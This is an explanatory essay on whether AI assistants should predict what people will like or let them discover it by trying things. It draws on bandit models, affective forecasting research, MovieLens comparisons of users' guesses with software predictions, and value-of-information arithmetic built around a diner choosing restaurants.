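# When AI assistants should predict what people will like and when they should let them find out

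## What an assistant replaces when it predicts what someone will like

Preference discovery is learning what one likes or values by trying things and noticing how one responds. People do it with food, music, jobs, cities and ways of living. Recommender systems and AI assistants now offer a shortcut, a prediction or choice that replaces some of a person's own trials. Suppose Ruth has just moved to a new city, has never eaten Romanian food, and lives on a street with a Romanian restaurant. She could try the restaurant, or she could ask the assistant on her phone whether she would like the food and, if it predicts that she wouldn't, eat Thai food again.

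*Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) also uses Romanian food as its example of something people may not know they like until they visit a restaurant. It adds that any one visit may be unusually good or bad. A single dinner therefore gives Ruth rather noisy evidence about her taste, and if the cook has a bad night, she may reject the whole cuisine. The assistant's prediction is also evidence, and it takes her almost no time or money to get, but if she stays away because of it, she misses what she would have learned from the dinner.

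### Exploring and exploiting

Ruth faces a trade-off between exploration, which is trying uncertain options to learn about them, and exploitation, which is taking the best known option. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) explains it with a "restaurant problem" much like hers. A newcomer to a city finds a favourite restaurant after some trial and error, and from then on has to choose between going back and looking further. Each evening the newcomer tries somewhere else, they miss a dinner at their favourite. If they stop looking too early, they may never find the place they would have preferred. No single rule solves the problem in every environment.

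People explore in at least two ways, according to the studies Morishita and Suzuki review. In random exploration a person sometimes picks an option that seems worse, more or less by chance. In directed exploration she leans towards the options she knows least about. A standard formula for directed exploration, the upper confidence bound, gives every option a score:

average so far + √(2 ln *n* / *nᵢ*)

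Here *n* is the number of meals Ruth has eaten out and *nᵢ* is the number at restaurant *i*. The second term is a bonus for unfamiliarity. Suppose Ruth rates meals from 0 to 4. She has eaten 19 Thai dinners that average 3.2, and one Romanian dinner that she gave a 2. The Thai place scores 3.2 + 0.56 = 3.76 and the Romanian place scores 2 + 2.45 = 4.45. By this formula she should try the Romanian place again, because one mediocre meal is too little to judge it by.

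How long Ruth will stay in the city also matters. Pandya and colleagues used a version of the formula that multiplies the bonus by a factor falling from 1 at the first choice to 0 at the last. If Ruth is about to leave and the factor is 0.2, the Thai place wins by 3.31 to 2.49, because she will have few chances to use anything she learns. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* makes the same point with a student choosing between a maths class she is sure to ace and a photography class she knows nothing about. The ideal choice would average over every future that could follow from either class, but no brain can do that, so people use rules of thumb.

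A computer does this sort of arithmetic better than Ruth does, but it needs her ratings as input, and she has none for a cuisine she has never tried.

### What she can judge before she eats

Ruth can learn some things about the restaurant without eating there. Nelson's *Advertising as Information* separated "search qualities", which a buyer can determine by inspection before paying, from "experience qualities", which she cannot. The style of a dress is a search quality, and the taste of a brand of canned tuna is an experience quality. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which ordinary use does not reveal either. For example, a patient who has had an appendix out cannot tell whether it was diseased. At Ruth's restaurant, the prices are search qualities, the sourness of the soup is an experience quality, and whether the pork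 is organic is a credence quality.

Nelson's argument about advertising also applies to assistants. Advertisements for search qualities have to be roughly accurate, since buyers can check before they pay. For experience qualities, buyers learn very little from the wording of an advertisement, because even the maker of the least soothing stomach remedy has every reason to call it the most soothing. The buyer's main power is to not buy again, which she can use only after trying the product. An assistant that could reliably predict how Ruth will respond to sour soup would give her information she can't get from the menu or an advertisement. Shortcuts are therefore most attractive for experience qualities, where people have had to rely on trials.

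Ruth also doesn't know what she likes, whereas Nelson's tuna buyer may know what she likes and be unsure only whether this tin has it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) adapts the three categories to this problem. In its version, a person can state a preference about a search feature as soon as someone asks. For an experience feature she needs to see examples first, and for a credence feature she needs an explanation.

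They then asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and took them through ten features, such as neckline and material. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everybody. When people asked for examples and got them, they went on to state a preference 85% of the time; with explanations it was 75%. That is a low bar, since any written answer counted and nobody put on a sweater. The variation between people seems the more useful finding. Ruth's neighbour may know at once how sour he likes his soup while Ruth needs a spoonful, and a fixed questionnaire will serve one of them badly. (The same authors built a benchmark, CoShop, to test whether shopping agents can cope with users like Ruth.)

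### Revealing, forming or changing a taste

The phrase "finding out what you like" suggests that the taste was already there. Sometimes it was, as when a student takes a photography class and discovers a taste she didn't know she had.

A trial can also form a preference. Ruth may have no view about sour soup, not even a hidden one, until she has eaten it a few times and has something to compare. Saracay and colleagues draw on a line of psychological research holding that people construct many preferences as they meet options and learn about them. A trial can also change a settled taste. Ruth dislikes tripe, spends a winter eating it with Romanian friends, and ends up ordering it herself. She might come to like a dish partly because she keeps choosing it.

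If the dinner would only reveal Ruth's taste, a prediction about it is right or wrong, and a good enough one could in principle replace the dinner. If the dinner would help form her taste, there is no fact yet about whether she likes the food. The assistant can at best predict what she would come to like, which may depend on which dishes she tries first and who she eats with. If the dinner would change her taste, her preferences afterward will differ from the ones she had when she asked, and someone has to decide which count.

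The formal models mostly describe trials that reveal a preference the person already has. Computer scientists study exploration with "multi-armed bandits", imaginary slot machines with several arms, and in the standard version each arm's average payoff is fixed before play begins. Even Saracay and colleagues, who write of constructing preferences, give their simulated user a target item at the start. That item's features determine what the user will turn out to prefer, and the user never revises a preference once it has formed. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences are less stable. These models are therefore probably a fair guide to whether Ruth will enjoy a cuisine, but a much weaker guide to any taste that the trial itself would create or change.

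### Four things an assistant can do

An assistant takes the most complete shortcut when it predicts what someone will like and then chooses for them. For example, it predicts which restaurant Ruth would enjoy most and books it. This is delegation, which means letting another person or a system choose for you. Ruth finds out whether she likes that restaurant but learns nothing about the others the assistant considered.

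A milder form of help is to narrow the options. Uber says its Uber Eats recommender first cuts the catalogue of restaurants and dishes down to a set of candidates, then ranks them for the individual customer. The customer still chooses, but she is unlikely to find a restaurant that was removed in the first step, so the shortlist has replaced some trials without her noticing.

Suggestions affect exploration even when people ignore them. Pandya and colleagues had 52 people play a game with six slot machines, thirty plays to a game. Before each play, the person named a machine, saw which one a program suggested, and then chose freely. People switched to the program's suggestion only about 4% of the time, roughly once a game. Yet the suggestions influenced which machines they chose on later plays, and some programs influenced those choices far more than others. People choosing dinner may respond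 differently from people playing a short game for points, but a designer still shouldn't assume that an ignored suggestion has no effect.

An assistant can also explore in Ruth's place by deciding what she tries next, though she still has to eat the food herself. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models this. In each round, a person asks for an option, and the assistant gives her either that option or a different one. The assistant has a record of what she asked for and what she got, but not of how much she enjoyed it. Good strategies tended to have three stages. The assistant first serves her a range of options so that she gets a fair idea of each, then lets her choose for a while, and finally keeps serving whatever she has settled on.

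An assistant can go wrong when it assumes that a person who is still learning what she likes already knows. Suppose Ruth would average 3.5 at the Romanian place if she kept going, but her one dinner there was a 2. If she always asks for whatever has been best so far, she asks for Thai. An assistant that copies her most frequent request also serves Thai, so she never eats at the Romanian place again. Chan and colleagues proved that a pair like this can get stuck on the worse option permanently. They also proved that the assistant can prevent this by continuing to try every option occasionally, but less and less often, provided that Ruth asks most often for whatever has averaged best for her.

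One of their results is odd and, I think most readers would agree, rather encouraging for fickle diners.

A person who returns to a restaurant after every good meal and switches after every bad one does poorly alone, because she leaves good restaurants after a single bad meal. With the right assistant, she can do as well as the best possible learner, because the assistant can tell from each request whether her last meal was good.

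The last kind of help is to arrange trials for the user and let her judge the results. An assistant might propose three small plates at the Romanian place and ask Ruth afterwards which she would order again. The delivery company DoorDash does something similar. According to Recohut's *Doordash Contextual Bandit*, its system suggests new types of cuisine to gauge customers' interest, and otherwise recommends the ones they like most. DoorDash gives the example of a sushi-lover who arrives in a town known for Korean food and may want either her usual sushi or the local barbecue. But the trial is meant to improve the company's model. The customer learns something only if she orders the barbecue and notices how she responds, and a designer who tracks only the model's accuracy won't know whether she learned anything.

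### How software predicts a taste

The classic method is collaborative filtering. It starts from a table with a row for each person, a column for each restaurant, and ratings or orders in the cells, most of which are empty. To predict Ruth's rating of the Romanian place, the system finds people whose past ratings resemble hers and averages their ratings of it, giving more weight to the people most similar to her. If a diner with a similarity of 0.9 gave it a 4 and one with a similarity of 0.3 gave it a 1, the prediction is (0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / 1.2 = 3.25. The calculation uses no information about how the food tastes. It resembles surrogation, which is predicting one's own enjoyment from the report of someone who has already had the experience, but it draws on many people's reports. The method works poorly for newcomers, who have no past ratings to compare. DoorDash starts them off with the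 preferences of the surrounding area and gives their own orders more weight as these accumulate. A language model is instead trained on text, including many reviews and conversations in which people describe what they like, so it can guess that someone who loves sauerkraut and smoked pork will like stuffed cabbage rolls. Ruth needs no rating history for this, but she does need to describe her taste, which is hard to do for features she has never experienced.

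In November 2026, Netflix began rolling out AI Discover, a new tab in its TV app, to a small group of US subscribers. *Netflix Adds AI Recommendation Option to TV App* (Cobb, 2026) describes how viewers pick a theme such as "Scare Me" or "Quick Watches", each with a preview clip, and get a list of titles. They can then make a more specific request or press "Something Different" for a new list, and a button beside each title lets them keep or remove it. Slashdot's *Netflix Launches First AI-Branded Content Recommendations Feature on TVs* (2026) adds that the feature also uses viewing history and trending titles, and quotes a *Variety* report that Netflix hopes it will help increase total watch time. The feature mostly narrows the options. The viewer still chooses what to play, and a bad choice wastes perhaps ten minutes of her time.

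The restaurant concierge from Zest comes closer to predicting and picking. Laguilles (2026), in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats*, reports that it works by text message, suggests places, weighs the tastes of everyone in a group chat and books tables. It can draw on up to two years of dining history, and users can connect a payment card to supply more. "We focus on where you've actually been," said the founder, Mario Gomez-Hall, contrasting Zest with assistants that ask people what they like. That is appealing if people describe their tastes badly. But a card statement showing that Ruth paid for 19 Thai dinners doesn't show how much she enjoyed them or whether she was still looking for something better. The same missing information gets the pair stuck in Chan and colleagues' model. Zest also uses stated preferences and reviews, which should help.

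### Questions for users and designers

Before Ruth takes a shortcut, or a designer builds one, they need answers to these questions:

1. Is the prediction better than the person's own guess?
2. What would a trial teach her that the prediction cannot?
3. Does finding out for oneself have value of its own, even when the prediction is right?
4. Will she be more satisfied if she chooses, or if she delegates?
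5. How much is at stake, and can she undo the choice?
6. Is she young enough that she is still working out who she is?
7. If the choice is about work, how much is it worth to try several fields early on?
8. How far can interest tests and algorithms replace that?
9. Can a recommender surprise her with things she turns out to like?
10. When one user's trial improves the predictions for everyone else, who should bear its cost?
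11. Can a tool help her test her own tastes, instead of testing them for her?
12. When the answers point in different directions, which should decide?

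## Checking whether the prediction beats the person's own guess

Ruth already has a guess about whether she will like Romanian food. She has read the menu in the window, she likes sauerkraut, and a colleague raves about the place. If the assistant's prediction is no more accurate than her guess, she has little reason to follow it. Much of the case for shortcuts rests on evidence that people predict their own enjoyment badly, but in the most direct comparison so far, a test of films, people's guesses were more accurate than the software's.

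### Why people misjudge what they will enjoy

People are rarely wrong about whether an experience will feel good or bad. Wilson and Gilbert's *Affective Forecasting* gives the example that people know a root beer will be more pleasant than a root canal. They are worse at predicting how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, and they usually overestimate both, which psychologists call the impact bias. In one study, college students expected that being randomly assigned to a desirable or an undesirable dormitory would make a large difference to their happiness a year later, but the two groups were then almost equally happy.

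One cause is that people focus on a single event and forget what else will be going on. A football fan imagining the days after a big win thinks about the win and leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. When researchers had fans think carefully about such things first, they made more moderate predictions. People also fail to foresee how quickly they will explain an event to themselves and get used to it. And they project their present state into the future, which can make them guess too low. For example, shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week.

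Most of this evidence concerns events such as a breakup or a failed bid for tenure, with feelings measured months or years later. It applies less well to a bowl of soup, which Ruth will finish before she has time to get used to it. The dormitory study also measured overall happiness, so a student could have been right that she would hate her room and still have been wrong about how happy she would be. These errors should therefore matter more when Ruth chooses a city than when she chooses a dinner, although she would be wise not to choose dinner while she is still full from lunch.

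### Borrowing another person's reaction

If imagination misleads people, they could ask someone who has already had the experience. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert et al. (2009) tested this in two experiments. In the first, with 25 undergraduates, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. They predicted more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with the same man than when they had his profile. The second, with 88 students, found the same for reactions to a peer's evaluation. Participants expected the opposite. In *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, Walsh and Ayton (2009) report that 75% of those in the speed-dating study thought the man's profile would help them more.

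An experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, described by Walsh and Ayton, suggests why surrogation works. People received a prize and then did a tedious task. Others who were about to do the same predicted how they would feel afterwards. Some knew what the prize was and predicted badly, apparently because they imagined the prize and overlooked the tedium. Predictions were accurate among the rest, who had only an earlier participant's report, because that participant's feelings already reflected both the prize and the task.

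Outside a laboratory, Ruth will usually have a description as well as someone's report, and she may trust her imagination over the report. Walsh and Ayton tested this with a questionnaire about kidney disease. They analysed answers from 591 people, nearly all students, who imagined being diagnosed and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of the disease and its treatment, another read only that ten patients with the condition reported an average happiness of 6.5, and a third read both. Predictions were closest to 6.5 among people who saw only the patients' score and furthest from it among people who read only the description. Even people who saw only the score expected to be less happy than the patients were. In four further studies, people still adjusted the score when the number of patients was different or the answer scale was longer.

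None of the respondents actually fell ill, so Walsh and Ayton used the patients' average as the right answer, and anyone who expected to differ from it counted as wrong. That may be fair for chronic illness, since they cite evidence that happiness varies little between people with and without such conditions. It would be much less fair for sour soup. If Ruth's neighbour loves the soup and she discounts his report because they rarely like the same food, she may well be right.

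### Whose reaction to borrow

Ruth could look for people whose tastes resemble hers. *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with an invented example. Sofia wants to know whether she would prefer *Batman* or *Fantastic Four*. Her five friends have seen both, and all six of them have rated three other films from 1 to 5.

| Film | John | Linda | Bob | Mary | Lou | Sofia |
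|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superman | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Spiderman | 4 | 4.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| X-Men | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Batman | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | ? |
| Fantastic Four | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | ? |

Bob and Sofia gave the same ratings to the three films they both rated. If she copies him, she expects to give *Batman* a 2 and *Fantastic Four* a 2.5, so she watches *Fantastic Four*. If she averages the ratings of all five friends, *Batman* scores higher, at 3.2 to 2.6. It also scores higher, at 3.5 to 2.25, if she averages only the two friends whose ratings correlate best with hers, Bob (1.00) and John (0.98). Her choice depends on how much she trusts that her taste matches Bob's.

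Sofia shouldn't put much trust in a match on only three films. Three films can be ranked in six ways, so a friend whose taste has nothing to do with hers will still rank them as she does one time in six. With five such friends, the chance that at least one matches her is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. With ten shared films, the chance that a given friend matches her whole ranking by luck is about one in 3.6 million.

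Analytis and colleagues ran simulations using real ratings of 100 jokes by 14,000 people. They tested how well different strategies predicted each person's rating of a joke, varying how many jokes that person had already rated. People with little experience did better by following the average of the whole crowd, even though tastes differed, because their estimates of who resembled them were so unreliable. With more experience, most people gained by relying on similar others. People with mainstream tastes gained almost nothing from this, since the average already suited them. People with unusual tastes stood to gain the most, but they did worst as newcomers because they couldn't yet tell who resembled them and the average was a poor guide to their tastes.

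So for her first Romanian dinner, Ruth should probably order what most diners like rather than what the one friend who shares her love of sauerkraut recommends. A recommender has the same problem when she has rated only a few meals. Adding more diners doesn't solve it, because more of them will also match her by luck.

### Software against friends, and against the person

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared recommender systems with human recommenders at predicting which jokes a person would find funny. The researchers chose jokes because people should have many advantages in judging humor. The software still outperformed strangers, friends and family, but people were reluctant to rely on it, partly because they believed they could understand a human recommendation more easily.

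This is good evidence that Ruth should prefer a decent recommender to her sister's advice. It doesn't show that she should prefer it to her own guess, because all of the human recommenders were predicting someone else's reaction. (With jokes it would be hard to test anything else, since a person who has read the joke no longer needs to predict.)

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) makes the missing comparison between people's own guesses and software's predictions. Its data come from MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota. In 2023 and 2024 the site's homepage asked members how they expected to rate films they said they hadn't seen. Members made 26,020 guesses, and in 551 cases, from 277 members, they rated the film at least a day later. Chen and colleagues compared those guesses with the site's own predictions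 and with three models they built. Matrix factorization gives every member and every film a list of numbers that stand for tastes and multiplies the two lists. The neighbourhood model uses the member's own ratings of the 20 most similar films. The third model combines all the software's predictions with facts about the film and the member.

| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average miss (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
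|---|---|---|---|
| Member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Combined model | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbourhood model | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorization | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| Film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

The members' guesses were clearly better on correlation and average error, but their lead over the trained models in ranking films was within the margin of error. MovieLens's own predictions did poorly. Films it predicted at five stars went on to average 3.8, while films that members guessed at five averaged 4.5.

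Chen and colleagues explain the result by splitting a rating into four parts:

rating = film's general appeal + member's generosity + personal match + noise

Software can estimate a film's general appeal and a member's generosity well when it has many ratings. It can estimate the personal match only as far as the member's past ratings reveal it. The member may also know that the trailer didn't interest her, or that she loves a director whose films she never rated. When Chen and colleagues removed the effects of general appeal and generosity, the members' guesses still correlated 0.63 with what remained, compared with 0.47 for the best software. Adding the member's guess to all the software's information reduced the mean squared error by 26%. Once they had the guess, the software's information brought no improvement they could distinguish from zero.

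The software caught up with members' own guesses on old, popular films. In 238 cases, members said they hadn't seen a film that they had rated, typically about four years before. Their guesses correlated 0.67 with those forgotten ratings, compared with 0.70 for matrix factorization's predictions and 0.73 for the neighbourhood model's. Most of these members had rated well over a thousand films, so the models had plenty of data on them.

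It is unclear how much of this applies to Ruth's dinner. The members were film enthusiasts, and they rated only films they had chosen to watch. An enthusiast can also tell a lot about a film from its cast, director and trailer. Ruth has far less to go on with a cuisine she has never tried, so her advantage over the software should be smaller and may disappear. Asking people to guess also demands effort from them. MovieLens members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, and their earlier guesses about other films were no substitute for a guess about the film in question. A prediction somewhat worse than Ruth's own guess may still be useful for the thousands of films she will never consider.

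### Language models as forecasters

The models in the MovieLens comparison worked mainly from ratings, but language models can also use what people write about their tastes. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) compared predictions from written descriptions of users' preferences with collaborative filtering. The text-based methods were much better for users with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. Combining text and histories worked best. A language model could also turn each description into a short table of readable features and keep most of its predictive value.

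Users can correct a profile they can read, and their corrections seem to help. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants edited the preference profiles that software had inferred for them, and the edits made its predictions more accurate. This fits the MovieLens result, where people also supplied something that their past behaviour didn't show.

A more ambitious approach is the "digital twin", a language model that receives a person's earlier survey answers and then answers new questions as that person would. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested twins built on six models, whose average accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. But the twins were weak at predicting which people would give higher answers to a given question. Most correlations were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the twins did no better than chance.

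A twin can be accurate without capturing anything personal. Suppose 70 of 100 diners like stuffed cabbage. A twin that answers "yes" for everyone is right 70% of the time, but it doesn't help Ruth find out whether she is one of the other 30. Twins also tend to give the sensible answer where people often don't. In one vaccine scenario, twins refused the vaccine between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model, whereas about 45% of people typically refuse it.

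Most tasks in that study were puzzles about judgement rather than questions about everyday tastes, and stronger models exist, so a twin given Ruth's restaurant reviews might do better. In a further test, on personality questions, twins given only a person's demographic details did worse than twins given relevant answers, and a well-chosen set of relevant answers worked nearly as well as everything on file. This suggests that an assistant predicting what Ruth will like for dinner should ask about food before asking for details such as her age.

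### How tests of predictions mislead

Ratings are noisy, so even a forecaster who knew a person's taste exactly would get some of them wrong. When MovieLens members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart, they gave the same number only 49% of the time, and the two ratings correlated 0.86. If each rating is a stable taste plus independent noise of the same size, a forecaster who knew the stable taste exactly would reach a correlation of √0.86, or about 0.93, with a single rating. The members' 0.69 looks better when compared with 0.93 instead of 1. Restaurant meals are probably noisier than films, because the cooking varies from night to night. If two ratings of the same dish correlated only 0.5, a forecaster who knew Ruth's stable taste exactly would reach only about 0.71. A low score for a food assistant might therefore reflect uneven cooking.

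Showing people a prediction may also change the rating that is supposed to test it. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Cosley and colleagues (2003) and Adomavicius and colleagues (2013), which found that people's ratings shift towards the prediction they are shown. Suppose the assistant shows Ruth a predicted rating of 4 for a dish that she would otherwise rate 2.5. If seeing the prediction moves her rating a third of the way towards it, she rates the dish 3, and the assistant's measured error falls from 1.5 to 1 even though its prediction is the same.

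Predictions can change a person's own guess too. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, ran a six-month field experiment with more than 1,000 MovieLens members. For each member, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site rated most promising into three groups: films the site could recommend, films it only asked about in surveys, and films it left alone. Members watched about 3.0% of the films in the first group, 1.4% in the second and 1.2% in the third. When members had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also moved their expectations towards the site's prediction. The researchers measured those expectations before viewing, so the experiment doesn't show that recommendations changed later ratings. But a guess that Ruth makes after seeing a recommendation partly reflects the recommender's prediction.

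People's choices about what to try also distort the comparison. In the MovieLens data, members later rated 10.2% of the unseen films they had guessed at five stars, but only 0.6% of those they had guessed at one. Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, and the members' guesses were still more accurate than the predictions. But the problem is serious for an assistant that steers people away from things. If it wrongly predicts that Ruth will dislike Romanian food, she eats Thai instead and nobody discovers the mistake, so its record will include the bad meals it recommended but not the good ones it talked her out of.

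A test can also underestimate the software by leaving out people's most recent ratings. When Chen and colleagues gave matrix factorization only the ratings available at the start of each month, its correlation was 0.42. With each member's latest ratings, the correlation rose to 0.54.

### A test a designer could run

Chen and colleagues suggest having people forecast their reactions to items and then assigning them the items to try. A team building a food assistant could do this with a few hundred volunteers and a caterer:

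1. Show each volunteer short descriptions of dishes she has never eaten, and ask how she expects to rate each one. Do this before she sees any prediction.
2. Save the assistant's prediction for the same dishes, using everything it has about her up to that moment. Save the average rating from other diners too, because an assistant that can't beat the average has learned nothing useful about her.
3. Pick at random which dishes she will eat, after removing any that she can't or won't eat for reasons of health or principle. Make sure that some are dishes the assistant would have advised her to skip.
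4. Let her eat and rate them without seeing the prediction. Serve a few of them again some weeks later, to find out how far her own ratings disagree.
5. For a separate, randomly chosen set of dishes, show her the prediction before she eats. If her ratings of those dishes sit closer to the predictions, the display is pulling them.

The designer can then compare the average misses of the volunteer, the assistant and the crowd, and should also try a blend of forecasts. Suppose Ruth rates three dishes 2, 4 and 3. She had guessed 3, 4 and 2, so she missed by 0.67 on average. The assistant had predicted 1.5, 2.5 and 4, and missed by 1. Averaging their forecasts for each dish gives 2.25, 3.25 and 3, which miss by only 0.33. The assistant predicted less accurately than Ruth, but blending in its forecasts still improved on her guesses because the two erred in opposite directions on every dish where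 both were wrong. Three dishes are too few to establish this, so the designer needs to see the same pattern across many volunteers.

Evaluators should also split the results by how well each volunteer knows the cuisine. The assistant's predictions may be more accurate than the guesses of people who have never eaten Romanian food but less accurate than those of people who grew up eating it. An overall average would hide this difference. If the difference appears, the assistant should offer newcomers a prediction and ask everyone else what they expect.

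## Working out what a trial would teach

Even if the assistant's prediction is more accurate than Ruth's own guess, she may do better to ignore it and eat at the Romanian place. Dinner there would give her stronger evidence than the prediction, and she could use it whenever she ate out afterwards. Whether that is worth risking a bad evening depends on the value of information, which is how much what a person learns from a trial or prediction should improve their later choices, on average.

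*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists the usual ways to measure what information is worth. Schlaifer (1959) used the expected gain in money, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) used the increase in expected utility, and Howard (1967) used the most a person should pay for the information. On all three measures, information is worth nothing unless it could change what the person does. If Ruth would go back to her Thai place no matter how good the cabbage rolls were, the dinner would teach her nothing she could use.

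### Ten dinners or three

Suppose a dinner at the familiar Thai place is worth 0.6 to Ruth. A dinner at the Romanian place is worth 1 if she likes the food and 0 if she doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely, and she will know which is true after one visit. She expects to eat out ten times.

If she never tries the new place, her ten dinners are worth 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 in total. If she tries it first, that dinner is worth 0.5 on average. The other nine are worth 0.8 each on average, because each is worth 1 if she liked the food and 0.6 if she went back to Thai. Her expected total is then 0.5 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.7. The trial lowers the expected value of the first dinner by 0.1 and raises that of every later dinner by 0.2, so it is worthwhile if she has at least two dinners left, including the trial.

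Now add an assistant whose predictions are right 80% of the time. After a negative prediction, there is still a 20% chance that she would like the food. With *n* dinners left, trying it first gives her

0.2 + (*n* − 1) × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.2 + 0.68(*n* − 1)

and staying with Thai gives her 0.6*n*. Trying is better when *n* is more than 6. Over ten dinners it wins by 6.32 to 6.0, so Ruth should try the place whatever the assistant predicts. She would have done that anyway, and the prediction is worth nothing to her.

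Over three dinners, the prediction does help. Without it, she would try the place and expect 0.5 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.1. With it, she stays with Thai after a negative prediction and gets 1.8. After a positive one, she tries the place and expects 0.8 + 2 × 0.92 = 2.64. The two predictions are equally likely, so her expected total is 2.22.

| Dinners left | Never try | Always try first | Try only after a positive prediction |
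|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 3.60 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 6.00 | 7.70 | 7.54 |

With ten dinners left, Ruth does worse if she obeys the assistant than if she has no assistant. One in five of its negative predictions is wrong, and each wrong one makes her miss ten dinners she would have loved.

Prediction therefore matters most when a choice will be repeated only a few times, such as dinner on a two-night trip. Even a perfect prediction would raise the ten-dinner total only to 8.0, 0.3 more than trying the restaurant. The gain is still 0.3 over a hundred dinners, because the prediction can spare her only one wasted evening. This holds only for a single new restaurant. In a city with hundreds, she can't try them all, so a prediction helps her decide where to start.

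The threshold of six dinners also depends on how accurate the prediction is. If it is right with probability *q*, trying after a negative prediction is worthwhile when the number of dinners, *n*, is more than 1.5*q*/(1 − *q*). At 90% accuracy Ruth needs at least 14 dinners, and at 95% at least 29. Unreliable trials also strengthen the case for relying on the assistant's prediction. If Ruth's first dinner had a one-in-five chance of misleading her and she never revised her verdict, trying first would give her 6.8 over ten dinners instead of 7.7.

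This arithmetic assumes that a bad dinner spoils only that dinner for her, which is wrong for expensive or irreversible trials. It also assumes that she is indifferent to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* proves that ranking information across separate decisions by expected utility is guaranteed to match ranking it by the price worth paying only if the person is risk-neutral. An assistant deciding whether a cautious Ruth would gain more from a trial dinner or a trial week in a new flat could get a different answer from each measure.

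### Whether people take the number of dinners into account

People explore more when they can use what they learn. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, had 65 people play games with two slot machines. The experimenters chose the machine for the first four plays of each game, and then people had either one free choice or six. People with six free choices were more likely than those with one to start with the machine they had seen less of. They were also more likely to start with the machine that had paid less so far, even when they had seen both equally often.

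The experimenters secretly repeated every game, and people often chose differently the second time. Wang and Wilson estimate that what people had seen in the game explains at least 14% of the variability in their exploration, and that up to 86% may be random. One unusual order may therefore not reflect a taste or a plan, so an assistant shouldn't conclude much from it.

### An assistant that never tastes the food

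In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, Ruth asks for restaurant *hₜ* on evening *t*. The assistant books restaurant *aₜ*, which may be a different one, and only Ruth experiences the reward, *rₜ*.

They score the pair by regret, the enjoyment lost by not always going to the best place. If μ(*k*) is the average enjoyment at restaurant *k* and μₘₐₓ is the highest of these averages, then

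regret after *T* dinners = Σ [μₘₐₓ − μ(*aₜ*)], summed over *t* = 1 to *T*

In the ten-dinner example, the expected regret, or shortfall from the perfect score of 8.0, is 2.0 for never trying the Romanian place and 0.3 for trying it first. A pair is "consistent", meaning it succeeds eventually, if its regret per dinner approaches zero as the number of dinners grows.

If Ruth already knows her taste but sometimes asks for the wrong restaurant, the assistant can help simply by booking whatever she requests most often. Suppose she asks for the better of two restaurants 70% of the time and the difference in value between them is 0.4. Alone, she loses an average of 0.12 per dinner. With the assistant, Chan and colleagues' bound on her total expected regret is 0.4/(√0.7 − √0.3)², or about 4.8, however long she lives there.

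If Ruth is still learning what she likes, the same assistant can keep her on a worse option. For example, one poor dinner might put her off the Romanian place for good. Suppose Thai is worth 0.6 to her and the Romanian place would average 0.8. If she has a one-in-five chance of getting stuck on Thai, her average loss is at least 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 per dinner, and it doesn't shrink as she has more dinners.

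If Ruth mostly asks for whichever restaurant has averaged best, the occasional trials that guarantee eventual success can become very rare. The assistant could hold them on evenings 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, taking the restaurants in turn, and book her most frequent request on the other evenings. That makes 10 trials in the first 100 dinners and 100 in the first 10,000, so their share falls from 10% to 1%. Every restaurant still gets an unlimited number of trials, so her averages become accurate and she eventually asks for the restaurants she likes best. There is no guaranteed limit on how long this takes, and Ruth may move away before it happens.

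The fickle diner who does so well with the right assistant follows a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift", which means she asks for the same restaurant after a good meal and switches after a bad one. Suppose one restaurant is good on 80% of evenings and another on 60%. Alone, she spends a third of her evenings at the worse one. She is easy to help because the assistant knows where she last ate, so it can tell from her next request exactly whether that meal was good. But the assistant has to treat her requests as reviews and often book a different restaurant from the one she asks for, and she has to keep following the rule.

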